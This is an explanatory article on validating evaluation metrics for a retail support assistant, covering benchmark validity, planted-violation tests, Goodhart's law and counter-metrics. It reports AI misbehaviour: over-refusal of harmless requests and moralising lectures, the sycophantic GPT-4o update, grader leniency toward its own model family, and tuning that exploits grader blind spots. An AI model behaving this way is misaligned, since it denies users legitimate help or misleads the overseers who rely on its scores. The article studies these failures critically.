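*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) examines how well published benchmarks support the claims made for them. A keyword search of titles and abstracts narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 2,189, and a language model cut these to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers chose 445 of those and coded each one's definition, tasks, scoring and claims.

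| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Take all their test items from conveniently available data | 12.3% |
| Take some of their items from such data | a further 27.0% |
| Use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Report uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Offer evidence of validity | 53.4% |

Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. The validity figure is generous because it counts papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.52, so small differences between the percentages mean little. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

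Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, which the retailer could apply as follows:

1. **Define the phenomenon.** Write down what counts as an insult and what doesn't.
2. **Measure only that phenomenon.** If the judge has to return its verdict in a fixed format, check that a formatting error never counts as an insult.
3. **Build a representative dataset.** Draw questions at random from the log, or from each topic in proportion.
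4. **Acknowledge the limits of reused data.** RealToxicityPrompts, for example, contains half-sentences from web pages, not customers' questions.
5. **Prepare for contamination**, which occurs when a model has seen the test in training. Keep some questions out of the assistant's instructions and examples.
6. **Use statistical methods to compare models.** Report the sample size and an interval.
7. **Analyse the errors.** Read the failures and ask whether they reflect the intended quality or something else.
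8. **Justify the measure's validity.** Explain each step from the definition to the number, and compare the test with existing ones.

They apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and judge it generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. They are more doubtful that the score measures logical reasoning. Models do markedly worse on newly written problems of the same kind, so some of the original scores probably reflect memorization.

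### Estimating the abilities behind scores

Large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, which makes unrelated benchmarks appear to measure the same thing. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tries to separate a model's abilities from its size and from the quirks of each test. The study uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of reasoning problems from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark.

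Two rival methods each leave something out. Latent factor models, which come from psychology, explain scores by a few hidden abilities plus an error for each test, but they ignore size. Observational scaling laws, from computer science, compress the scores into a few components and use these to predict results on other tests, but they make no allowance for errors in individual tests. Kearns's structured capabilities model estimates five abilities for each language model:

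ability = effect of size × log(number of parameters) + remainder

transformed score on a test = sum of (weight × ability) + error for that test

The weights show how much each test depends on each ability. The transformation allows for lucky guesses and for scores that rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off.

On the transformed scores, the new model did better than a latent factor model on two indices that penalise complexity, but slightly worse on four measures of raw fit. Kearns also credits it with removing a dominant factor that explained 72% of the shared variation and partly tracked size. But a latent factor model that left out size, fitted to the same transformed scores, also split the variation more evenly (41%, 37% and 14% for its three largest factors). The transformation therefore seems to explain the more even split.

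In the second comparison, Kearns withheld one set of problems at a time, estimated abilities from the other 18 sets, and used them to predict the top fifth of scores on the withheld set. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new model, 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. The gain over scaling laws was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set of problems. Pairing the errors by problem set suits the design better, but the gain is still not significant (p of about 0.18).

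The method needs many models and many tests, so the retailer can't use it, but it shows why agreement across models is weak evidence of validity. The average correlation between the 19 sets was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for size.

### Why two halves of a test agree

AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall, has public and private questions. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found a correlation of 0.991 between net scores on the two sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points. This is evidence that the score doesn't depend much on which questions a model gets. It also suggests that models had not gained much from seeing the public questions in training, since that would have raised their scores on the public set.

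Agreement between the net scores on the two sets is not evidence that the net score measures what a user needs, because both sets share the format, the scoring rule and the grader. If the grader wrongly rejected every answer given in unusual units, it would do so in both sets, and the two scores would still agree.

In classical test theory, the correlation between two equivalent halves of a test limits how strongly either half can correlate with anything else. The maximum is the square root of that correlation, here √0.991, or about 0.995, but there is no minimum. The net score could correlate at 0.9 with how often users get wrong answers, or at zero, and the two halves would agree just as closely.

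### Planting known violations

The most direct check is to put a known violation into a clean reply and see whether the metric moves:

1. Choose 100 replies that two members of staff have passed on the criterion.
2. Plant one violation in each and change nothing else. A second person confirms that it really breaks the rule and that the reply still reads naturally.
3. Grade the original and the altered reply separately, giving the grader everything it normally sees.
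4. Count a violation as caught only if the grader passes the original and flags the altered reply.
5. Mix altered replies into a full-sized sample and run the whole measurement, including staff review, without telling the reviewers.

*EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, uses the rule in step 4. Without that rule, a grader that flags everything would get a perfect score.

The retailer tries an obvious and a subtle violation for each criterion, with these invented results:

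| Criterion | Planted violation | Caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Insults | "Only an idiot would wash this coat." | 99 |
| Insults | "Most customers manage to read the label." | 58 |
| Hallucination | The deadline changes from 30 to 60 days | 94 |
| Hallucination | "Except earrings" disappears from the rule on returning jewellery | 37 |
| Style | An exclamation mark | 100 |
| Style | The apology moves from before the answer to after it | 76 |

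The judge catches openly abusive insults but misses many sarcastic ones, so the team adds sarcastic examples to its prompt and repeats the test on new replies. For style, the code check works, but the judge needs a clearer rule about what counts as an acknowledgement.

For hallucinations, the judge flags a wrong number much more often than a missing exception. The team can test further by keeping the reply the same and changing "30 days" to "60 days" on the help page, which makes a correct reply wrong. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may not be using the page at all. A pipeline can easily drop the page by mistake, and *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that judges miss defects when they don't have the evidence for them.

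Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, ran a large version of this test on medical answers. They inserted one error at a time, from a list of 13 types, and scored both versions against the same rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The scores often stayed the same, and in one example a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Twelve clinical reviewers checked 117 pairs, and in 80.3% of their reviews they judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

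Criteria that check particular facts accounted for much of the detailed rubrics' ability to tell correct answers from false ones. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues measured how often a correct answer outscored a false one, counting a tie as half. On the hardest errors, removing the fact-checking criteria from detailed rubrics lowered this rate from 0.792 to 0.662 and raised the share of ties from 3.6% to 39%. The rubrics were worse at detecting errors that their writers had not anticipated.

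Planted violations are usually easier to catch than real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested checks for software that answers questions from a database. Code checks caught every planted error of the kind they check for, and model judges caught 70% to 90%. But the overall score blocked only 43.7% of the wrong answers the software produced on its own. Planted violations can therefore reveal a faulty grader, but a grader that catches them may still miss real ones, so its score on planted violations can't replace a sensitivity measured on real replies.

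Step 5 checks the rest of the process. If the team adds 50 insults to 10,000 replies, the estimated rate should rise by about 0.5 percentage points. If it rises by only 0.3 points, the judge may be missing more insults than the team assumed, or the staff reviewers may be overruling correct flags.

### Changing something irrelevant

The opposite test changes something that should not matter and checks that the metric stays the same. The team also regrades the original replies to see how much the verdicts vary when nothing has changed, and counts new flags and lost flags separately because they can cancel out in the total.

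| Criterion | Starting replies | Irrelevant change | Flags before | Flags after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 100 clean replies about tools | "Wood file" becomes "bastard file", the name of a real tool | 0 | 38 |
| Hallucination | 100 replies with one unsupported claim | The reply gains a true sentence from the help page | 92 | 71 |
| Style | 100 replies that acknowledge a complaint first | The deadline changes from right to wrong | 4 | 19 |

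These invented results show three faults. The insult judge reacts to a word regardless of its meaning. The hallucination judge seems to score the overall impression, so adding a true sentence improves the score even though the false claim is still there. The style judge marks down the acknowledgement because a deadline is wrong, so a rise in hallucinations would also look like a decline in style.

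Older measures of factual accuracy had the same weakness as the hallucination judge. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024), researchers appended random sentences from the source document to summaries that contained errors. For most of the metrics, this often raised the score as much as correcting the error did.

Comparing a reply with an edited copy of it gives better evidence than a simple correlation. A judge may flag long replies for hallucination more often because it is biased against length, or because they contain more claims that could be wrong. If the team adds a sentence that makes no factual claims to a reply and the verdict changes, only the first explanation fits.

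Insults are so rare that 100 pairs are too few to test for them. If none of the 100 produces a new flag, the team can rule out only an effect larger than about 3%, which is 30 times the retailer's limit. The team therefore needs thousands of pairs, which a program can produce by swapping product names.

### Comparing scores with outcomes

Editing replies shows what affects the grader's scores, but not whether customers care about it. To find out, the team compares the metric with events outside the evaluation, such as complaints or corrections by staff. It can also run a live A/B test, which randomly assigns customers to one of two versions. Companies have published several such comparisons since 2025, with very different results.

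Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a model to predict whether a chatbot's reply would get a heart emoji (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, 2025). They used it to score replies from ten versions of the chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with changes in the rate of hearts in live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the low end is a strong correlation.

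This is close to the best case, because the offline score was built to predict the outcome it was compared with. Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of messages, often in chats about companionship or at the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues warn that slower outcomes, such as whether people keep using the product, are harder to predict. They also advise using the score only alongside checks on safety and factual accuracy.

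*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a weaker but still useful correlation between a model judge's ratings of proposed product strategies and the results of later live tests. The correlation was 0.668 for the judge's overall rating and 0.742 for its correctness rating alone.

Microsoft's results for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type, are much less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared five offline tests with 20 live experiments in two phases of development.

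| Offline score | Live outcome | Correlation, phase 1 | Correlation, phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated editing sessions | Suggestions accepted | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Simulated editing sessions | Suggestions dismissed | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy at completing code | Text still in place after five minutes | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Number of times the model suggests nothing | Text still in place after five minutes | 0.28 | −0.19 |
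| Ratio of acceptances to rejections in a test that imitates live use | Suggestions dismissed | −0.71 | −0.45 |

No correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but each phase had at most ten usable experiments, so the study could have missed real correlations. A higher score on the simulated sessions went with more dismissed suggestions and more suggestions shown, so this test may partly measure how often the model makes suggestions rather than how good they are.

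The closest case to the retailer's is Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users. Gupta, Lima Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, report a strong correlation between offline scores and live results. In A/B tests against earlier versions, a new agent for card-delivery questions raised a satisfaction score by 37 points and the share of problems solved without staff by 29 points. The correlation matters because these gains alone don't show that the offline scores could have picked out the better agent.

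### Choosing the outcome

A metric may also correlate weakly with an outcome because the outcome is a poor measure of what matters. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) found that the percentage of factually correct sentences was a poor indicator of how satisfied people were with a conversation. That could mean that factual accuracy matters little, or that people can't tell when a reply is wrong. For example, a customer wrongly told "You have 60 days" may be happy with the answer until the shop refuses the return. *GAUGE* (2026) supports the second explanation. Three annotators rated 150 conversations with agents that carried out tasks. The agent had failed at the task in 57.5% of the conversations they found satisfying and in 57.3% of all 150, so satisfaction didn't help predict success.

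Outcomes can also conflict. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can raise satisfaction with its AI agent by passing difficult cases to staff, but this lowers the share of cases the agent solves alone.

Even a good A/B test can miss a fault. In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy* reports that offline evaluations generally looked good and that users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that something was off. Willison (2025) thinks the company's biggest mistake was trusting the test results over these testers' judgment.

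The retailer should therefore choose a different outcome for each criterion:

- **Hallucinations:** corrections by staff and disputes over returns. The comparison has to run for at least two months, because a customer with a wrong deadline finds out only when the shop refuses the return.
- **Style:** complaints and repeat questions in an A/B test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in complaints from 2% to 1.5%, the team needs about 10,800 conversations per version, or two weeks of traffic.
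- **Insults:** expert review. At a rate of 0.05%, 25,000 conversations contain about 12 insults and, at 2%, 500 complaints. Even if every insulted customer complained, chance variation in the total would hide it.

Expert review is an imperfect standard. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found correlations between model judges and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Correlation is also unaffected by constant errors, so a judge that rates every answer two points too high can still have a correlation of 1 with experts.

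The team can compare individual replies as well as releases. If 12% of customers with a flagged reply contact the shop again within a week, against 5% of the others, the flags probably track a problem that matters to customers. The team should compare replies on the same topic, since refund questions may produce both more errors and more repeat contacts. Comparing releases requires many of them. Across ten releases, a correlation of 0.5 is consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86.

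### When a crude metric is enough

Many developers would say they only need a metric to detect when a release breaks something, and a crude metric can do that even if it isn't a valid measure of toxicity or style. Gong and colleagues at Microsoft had a set of 19 cases that a model must handle well. Scores on the set had almost no correlation with live outcomes, but the team still found it useful for screening out models with known faults.

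The argument holds for large changes. Suppose a judge catches only 40% of condescending replies and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. If the true rate jumps from 1.3% to 10%, the flagged rate rises from about 2.5% to 5.8%, an obvious difference in a sample of 1,000 replies. If the true rate rises only to 2%, the flagged rate reaches 2.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Perspective's scores matched political incivility poorly, but they would probably have jumped if a release had started swearing at customers.

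A crude metric can flag problems if the grader and questions stay the same and the fault it detects is always unwelcome. For example, the retailer might search replies for "60 days", a deadline that appears on none of its pages. Any match is worth investigating, but a release with no matches can still give other wrong deadlines. The team should therefore use this check to stop releases, not to approve them or rank versions that both pass.

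The alarm also fails if a release changes how the metric relates to the fault. The retailer could use average reply length as a rough sign of completeness, because its short replies have usually left out the next step. After the team tells the assistant to be brief, the average falls from 90 words to 60 and the alarm goes off, although every reply may still include the next step. If a later version drops the next step but adds a friendly closing paragraph, the average rises and the alarm does not go off.

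## What happens when a model is tuned to a metric

Average reply length stopped tracking completeness as soon as the retailer's team asked for shorter replies. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. It holds that an observed statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it to steer. Teams steer a language model by a metric when they edit prompts or train the model to improve its score, or when they test many versions and keep the one that scores best. Even if nobody cheats, a team that tries 30 prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one will favour any prompt that happens to produce faults the grader misses.

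An assistant can use a shortcut to improve its score on each of the three criteria. It can lower its hallucination rate by abstaining more often or saying less, and its toxicity score by avoiding subjects that often attract abuse. It can raise its style score by following surface rules while its replies become less useful.

### How tuning weakens a grader

In the test with planted violations, the retailer's judge caught 99% of blunt insults and 58% of sarcastic ones. Suppose the assistant produces six of each in 10,000 replies. The judge's sensitivity for that mix is 79%, so it flags about nine of the 12. The team tries several new instructions and keeps the version with the fewest flags. That version produces no blunt insults but 12 sarcastic ones, and the judge flags about seven.

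The judge raises a quarter fewer flags, but customers receive as many insults as before. Its sensitivity has dropped to 58% because tuning removed the insults it detected most reliably.

Tuning can also bring real improvement. If the new version had kept only the six sarcastic remarks, the number of insults would have halved. Early gains are often real, but the score becomes less reliable as the easily detected faults disappear.

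### Detoxification in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind documented both effects in an early study of toxicity, *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They used three methods to try to lower the RealToxicityPrompts scores of a model with 1.4 billion parameters. First, they removed from its training text the web pages that Perspective rated as toxic. At the strictest setting, only 22% of the pages remained. Second, they generated up to four continuations and returned the first that another classifier rated as clean, or the least toxic if none was. Third, they steered the model away from toxic text as it wrote.

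| Version | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Strictest training filter | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Both filters | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The best earlier method had reached 0.49 and 0.17, so the two filters together cut those figures by factors of six and 17.

At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations per version. Average human toxicity ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, so the methods did make the model less toxic. But people judged most of the continuations that still scored high to be harmless. Welbl and colleagues report that for texts scoring above 0.75, the average human rating dropped almost to zero under the strongest measures, while Perspective's average stayed at about 0.85. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored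 above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

When few toxic texts remain, most toxicity flags are false. Further tuning against those flags would teach the model to avoid the word "gay" more than to avoid abuse.

The filters had already made the model worse at predicting text by or about some groups. Welbl and colleagues measured this by the model's loss, which is higher when it predicts a text poorly. The original model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but training on filtered text hurt its predictions more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase afterward. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in White-aligned English. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) had found the same difference between dialects.

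Raters' assessments of how grammatical, comprehensible and consistent the text was changed by at most four percentage points, so reading the continuations for quality would not have revealed the loss of coverage.

### Refusing harmless requests

A modern chat model can avoid a sensitive subject by refusing to discuss it. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models. Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe answer. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

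| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests with an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across the 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was close to zero (−0.03). Airavata refused two-fifths of the harmless requests and still gave unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of safety.

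The correlation is across models that differ in many other ways, so it doesn't show that a developer can make one model more cautious without drawbacks. The figures for unsafe answers are also less certain than those for refusals, because the two model judges Al Hasan and Biswas used agreed well about over-refusal but much less about harm. The table uses the verdicts of a Llama model.

Some refusals resembled the false flags in 2021. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.32% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. The closely related Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who had written only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

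*RefusalBench* (2026) found a similar problem in biology, where ranking models by refusal rate misorders them on how well they separate dangerous requests from benign ones. On its leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every dual-use prompt (one with both legitimate and harmful uses) but also 32% of the benign ones. Grok 4.20 refused 82% of the dual-use prompts and 3% of the benign ones. Whether a model should refuse a dual-use prompt depends partly on who is asking, so even the better-balanced score includes a policy choice.

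### Whether newer models refuse less

Anthropic publishes both rates for its recent models, so readers can see what happens when the same model becomes more cautious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 compares models with no standing instructions to the same models in the company's consumer product, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. A "safe response" is one that doesn't help with the requested harm.

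| Model | Safe responses, no system prompt | Harmless requests refused, no system prompt | Safe responses, consumer product | Harmless requests refused, consumer product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |

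For all four models, the system prompt raised both the share of safe responses and the share of harmless requests refused. But the trade-off can improve from one model to the next. In the consumer product, Fable 5.1 was about as safe as Fable 5 and refused about 40% fewer harmless requests. Without the system prompt, Fable 5.1 was less safe than Fable 5, so a developer who doesn't use that prompt doesn't get the same result.

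OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and was less likely to refuse harmless ones. Part of this progress may come from a change in what training rewards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's move away from training models to choose between full compliance and refusal. The newer method penalises unsafe output according to its severity and rewards helpfulness, including offers of a safer alternative. GPT-5, trained this way, was safer on dual-use prompts and more helpful than the earlier o3. The two models differ in other ways, but OpenAI saw similar gains in controlled experiments.

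Other evidence is less encouraging. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), which covers national security and public safety, found no model that scored both below 15% for harmful compliance and below 2% for over-refusal. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that a new training method for small open models balanced the two better than an earlier method, but some of the models still refused a noticeable share of ordinary requests.

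Products also add separate filters, so users encounter more than the model's own refusals. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5's safeguards redirected about 8% of the tasks in its main index to an older model. Vals AI, another testing company, reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic's table leaves these filters out, but the company says Fable 5.1's filters block fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5's did at launch.

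A model can also start lecturing users instead of refusing. Anthropic scores replies separately for a "wet blanket" tone, which is excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The model behind Fable 5.1 scored worse on this than its predecessor, despite its very low refusal rate. A customer who asks which kitchen knife is best for boning a chicken may find a warning about knife crime hardly better than a refusal.

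### A prompt that raised one score and lowered others

Changing a prompt can improve one quality and worsen another, even without any training. In the experiment on generic prompts described earlier, Commey tested Qwen 2.5 7B as well as Llama 3 8B. The "improved" prompt told the models to output only what the user requested, return valid structured data, cite sources and refuse disallowed requests. The table gives the number of cases that passed every check.

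| Task | Llama 3 8B, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting details (20 cases) | 20 → 18 | 20 → 20 |
| Answering from documents (15 cases) | 14 → 12 | 14 → 13 |
| Following instructions (15 cases) | 8 → 10 | 7 → 8 |
| Total (50 cases) | 42 → 40 | 41 → 41 |

A team that tuned its prompt only for instruction-following would have adopted the change for both models. For Qwen, even the total would not have shown the loss on one task, because a gain on another cancelled it. Average response times also fell on all three tasks, which would have made the new prompt look even better.

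Llama's two extraction failures came from putting formatting marks around otherwise usable data, which the new prompt specifically banned. In its two new failures on documents, it made claims that the sources didn't support. Commey blames general rules that conflicted with the specific ones, but the follow-up experiment supports this only for extraction. Adding the rules alone didn't change the document score. The score fell only when Commey combined the rules with the system prompt, and instruction following improved only then too. The models ran without random variation, so five repeats gave identical results and don't show how the prompts would do on other cases.

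### Surface rules and longer answers

Suppose the retailer tunes its assistant to the 12 style rules, and the assistant tells the customer with the cracked kettle, "I'm sorry the lid arrived cracked. Fill in the returns form to get a refund." The reply acknowledges the problem, gives the next step and stays far below 120 words. But it omits the 30-day deadline, so a customer who waits five weeks will lose the refund.

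By contrast, rubrics that award points for useful content favor longer answers, which have more chances to earn points. OpenAI therefore adjusts HealthBench scores for length. A 2,000-character answer keeps its score, each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100, and shorter answers gain points at the same rate.

| Model | Average length in characters | Raw score | Adjusted score |
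|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

The adjustment reverses the order of the two models. It also gives developers a reason to shorten responses, because cutting 500 characters gains almost three points, provided the lost content was worth less than that. OpenAI doesn't mention the penalty in the models' prompts, so a model can't simply read the rule, but selecting model versions by adjusted score would still favour brevity.

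### Counter-metrics

A counter-metric measures what a team is likely to damage while improving its main metric. Each of the retailer's criteria needs one.

| Main metric | Cheap way to improve it | Counter-metric | How the counter-metric can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | Abstain | Share of answerable questions that get a supported answer | The assistant answers but leaves out a condition |
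| Toxicity rate | Avoid questions about religion, disability or sexuality | Refusals of harmless questions on these subjects | The assistant lectures the customer instead of refusing |
| Style adherence | Use short, safe templates | Share of customers who solve their problem without a second contact | Some customers give up |

A model penalised for inventing software packages can avoid the penalty by naming no packages at all. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues added a counter-metric to training, a reward for naming real packages. A third term discourages changes to the model's other behaviour.

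Counter-metrics can also fail to detect damage. Welbl and colleagues proved that if an output filter lets through at least a fraction ε of any kind of text, it can raise the per-token loss on an n-token text by at most −ln(ε) ÷ n. A filter that blocks 99% of the model's text about actresses would raise the per-token loss on a 100-token text about them by no more than 0.046, which anyone using loss to check for lost coverage could easily overlook.

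### A trade-off for the retailer

The retailer wants to lower its assistant's hallucination rate from 5%. The rate includes only unsupported claims that the assistant states as fact. The retailer compares the current assistant with three alternatives on the same 1,000 questions, 900 of which the help pages answer. The cautious version answers only when it is certain. The very cautious version is tuned further, on the hallucination rate alone. The routed version keeps the current assistant but sends staff the 100 questions that the help pages don't answer. This assumes that the software can recognise all 100.

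The financial results use the earlier figures of $3 saved per correct reply, $27 lost per wrong reply and $1 in running costs per question. The last column adds the $20 that a wrong reply costs the customer.

| Version | Supported answers | Unsupported, stated as fact | Unsupported, hedged | Answerable questions answered with support | Result for the retailer | Result including customers' costs |
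|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 846 | 50 | 16 | 94% | −$244 | −$1,564 |
| Cautious | 640 | 14 | 5 | 71% | $407 | $27 |
| Very cautious | 380 | 3 | 1 | 42% | $32 | −$48 |
| Routed | 846 | 27 | 9 | 94% | $566 | −$154 |

The very cautious version has by far the lowest hallucination rate, 0.3%, but it is never the best choice on cost, because it answers fewer than half of the questions it could answer and still costs $1,000 to run. The routed version is best if the team counts only the retailer's costs. If the team also counts customers' costs, the cautious version does better than the routed one, because having fewer wrong replies then matters more than the 206 answers it gives up.

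The team should decide before tuning how far it will let the counter-metric fall, because choosing the limit afterwards would let it justify whichever version it already preferred. If the team requires supported answers to at least 85% of answerable questions, only the routed version improves on the current one. If it accepts 70%, the cautious version does too.

Large developers face the same choice. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 abstained less than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience and gave more correct and more incorrect answers, so its net score was about the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model made slightly more hallucinated claims than Opus 4.8 but was more accurate overall. Judged only by the number of errors, both new models would look worse than their predecessors.

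### Hidden tests and separate graders

A hidden test set contains questions that nobody uses for writing prompts, training or choosing between versions. It shows whether an improvement extends beyond the cases used in tuning. Liu and colleagues' method cut the share of invented packages by 79.9% on the prompts used for training and by 65.4% on new prompts of the same kind. On different tasks, the reduction was 34.0% for installation commands and only 12.8% for code generation. A hidden set of similar prompts would have revealed the decline from 79.9% to 65.4% but not the much smaller reductions on the other tasks, so the hidden set should also include tasks that differ from those used in tuning.

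OpenAI tested Astra partly on material that had not been used in its training. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had produced no training data, and OpenAI built several alignment tests after Astra's training had ended.

A hidden set becomes less reliable as the team reuses it to choose between versions. Suppose the retailer has 20 versions that all hallucinate in 5% of replies, and it tests each on the same 500 hidden questions. If their errors are independent, the lowest measured rate will be about 3.3% by chance. The team should use the set only to test the version it has already chosen, and replace the questions once the results have influenced further changes.

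The retailer should also use different graders for tuning and release, for example a model judge for tuning and staff labels for release. Welbl and colleagues partly did this when they filtered output with one classifier and scored it with Perspective. But they filtered the training text with Perspective, because it matched the automatic test most closely, which repeats the circular use described earlier. The separate classifier and Perspective had also both learned from online comments, so they probably shared some mistakes.

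If a team has to use a judge from the same model family as the assistant, it should at least remove any mention of which model wrote the reply. Anthropic found that the model behind Fable 5.1 graded bad behaviour slightly more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. The difference was only 0.1 points out of 10, but it could matter when two versions have close scores.

### Reading samples and retiring tests

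Reading replies by hand can reveal patterns that a rate doesn't show. Anthropic's policy experts read conversations in each area of harm as well as checking the scores. Without a system prompt, the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes refused a request and then gave related practical detail. In one case, it declined to name a drug dose but explained how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades such replies strictly, so some of these failures may be acceptable harm reduction, which can't be judged from the percentage alone.

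The retailer's team should read 100 or 200 replies from each candidate release, including some that every grader passed, without knowing which version wrote them. That is enough to notice if the assistant has begun to lecture customers or repeat a template, but the team could miss rare faults, since a release with a true fault rate of 1.5% can still produce 200 clean replies.

Tests also need replacing when nearly every version passes. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* describes an older example, in which the model responded safely to 99.78% of harmful requests but refused 0.23% of benign ones, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first test left little room for improvement, so the second was more informative.

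OpenAI has dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents and tools because recent models had saturated them. It also now recommends HealthBench Professional over the original HealthBench, after finding that gains on the newer test were much better predictors of gains on other held-out tests. Anthropic replaced its test of influence operations (covert campaigns to manipulate opinion) with one that includes less obvious requests and counts partial help as a failure.

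Replacing a test breaks the record of progress, since scores on the old and new tests aren't comparable. The retailer can link the two sets of scores by running both tests on the same release of the model. It should then keep running the old test to catch regressions, because a release that fails questions every earlier release passed has probably become worse in some way.
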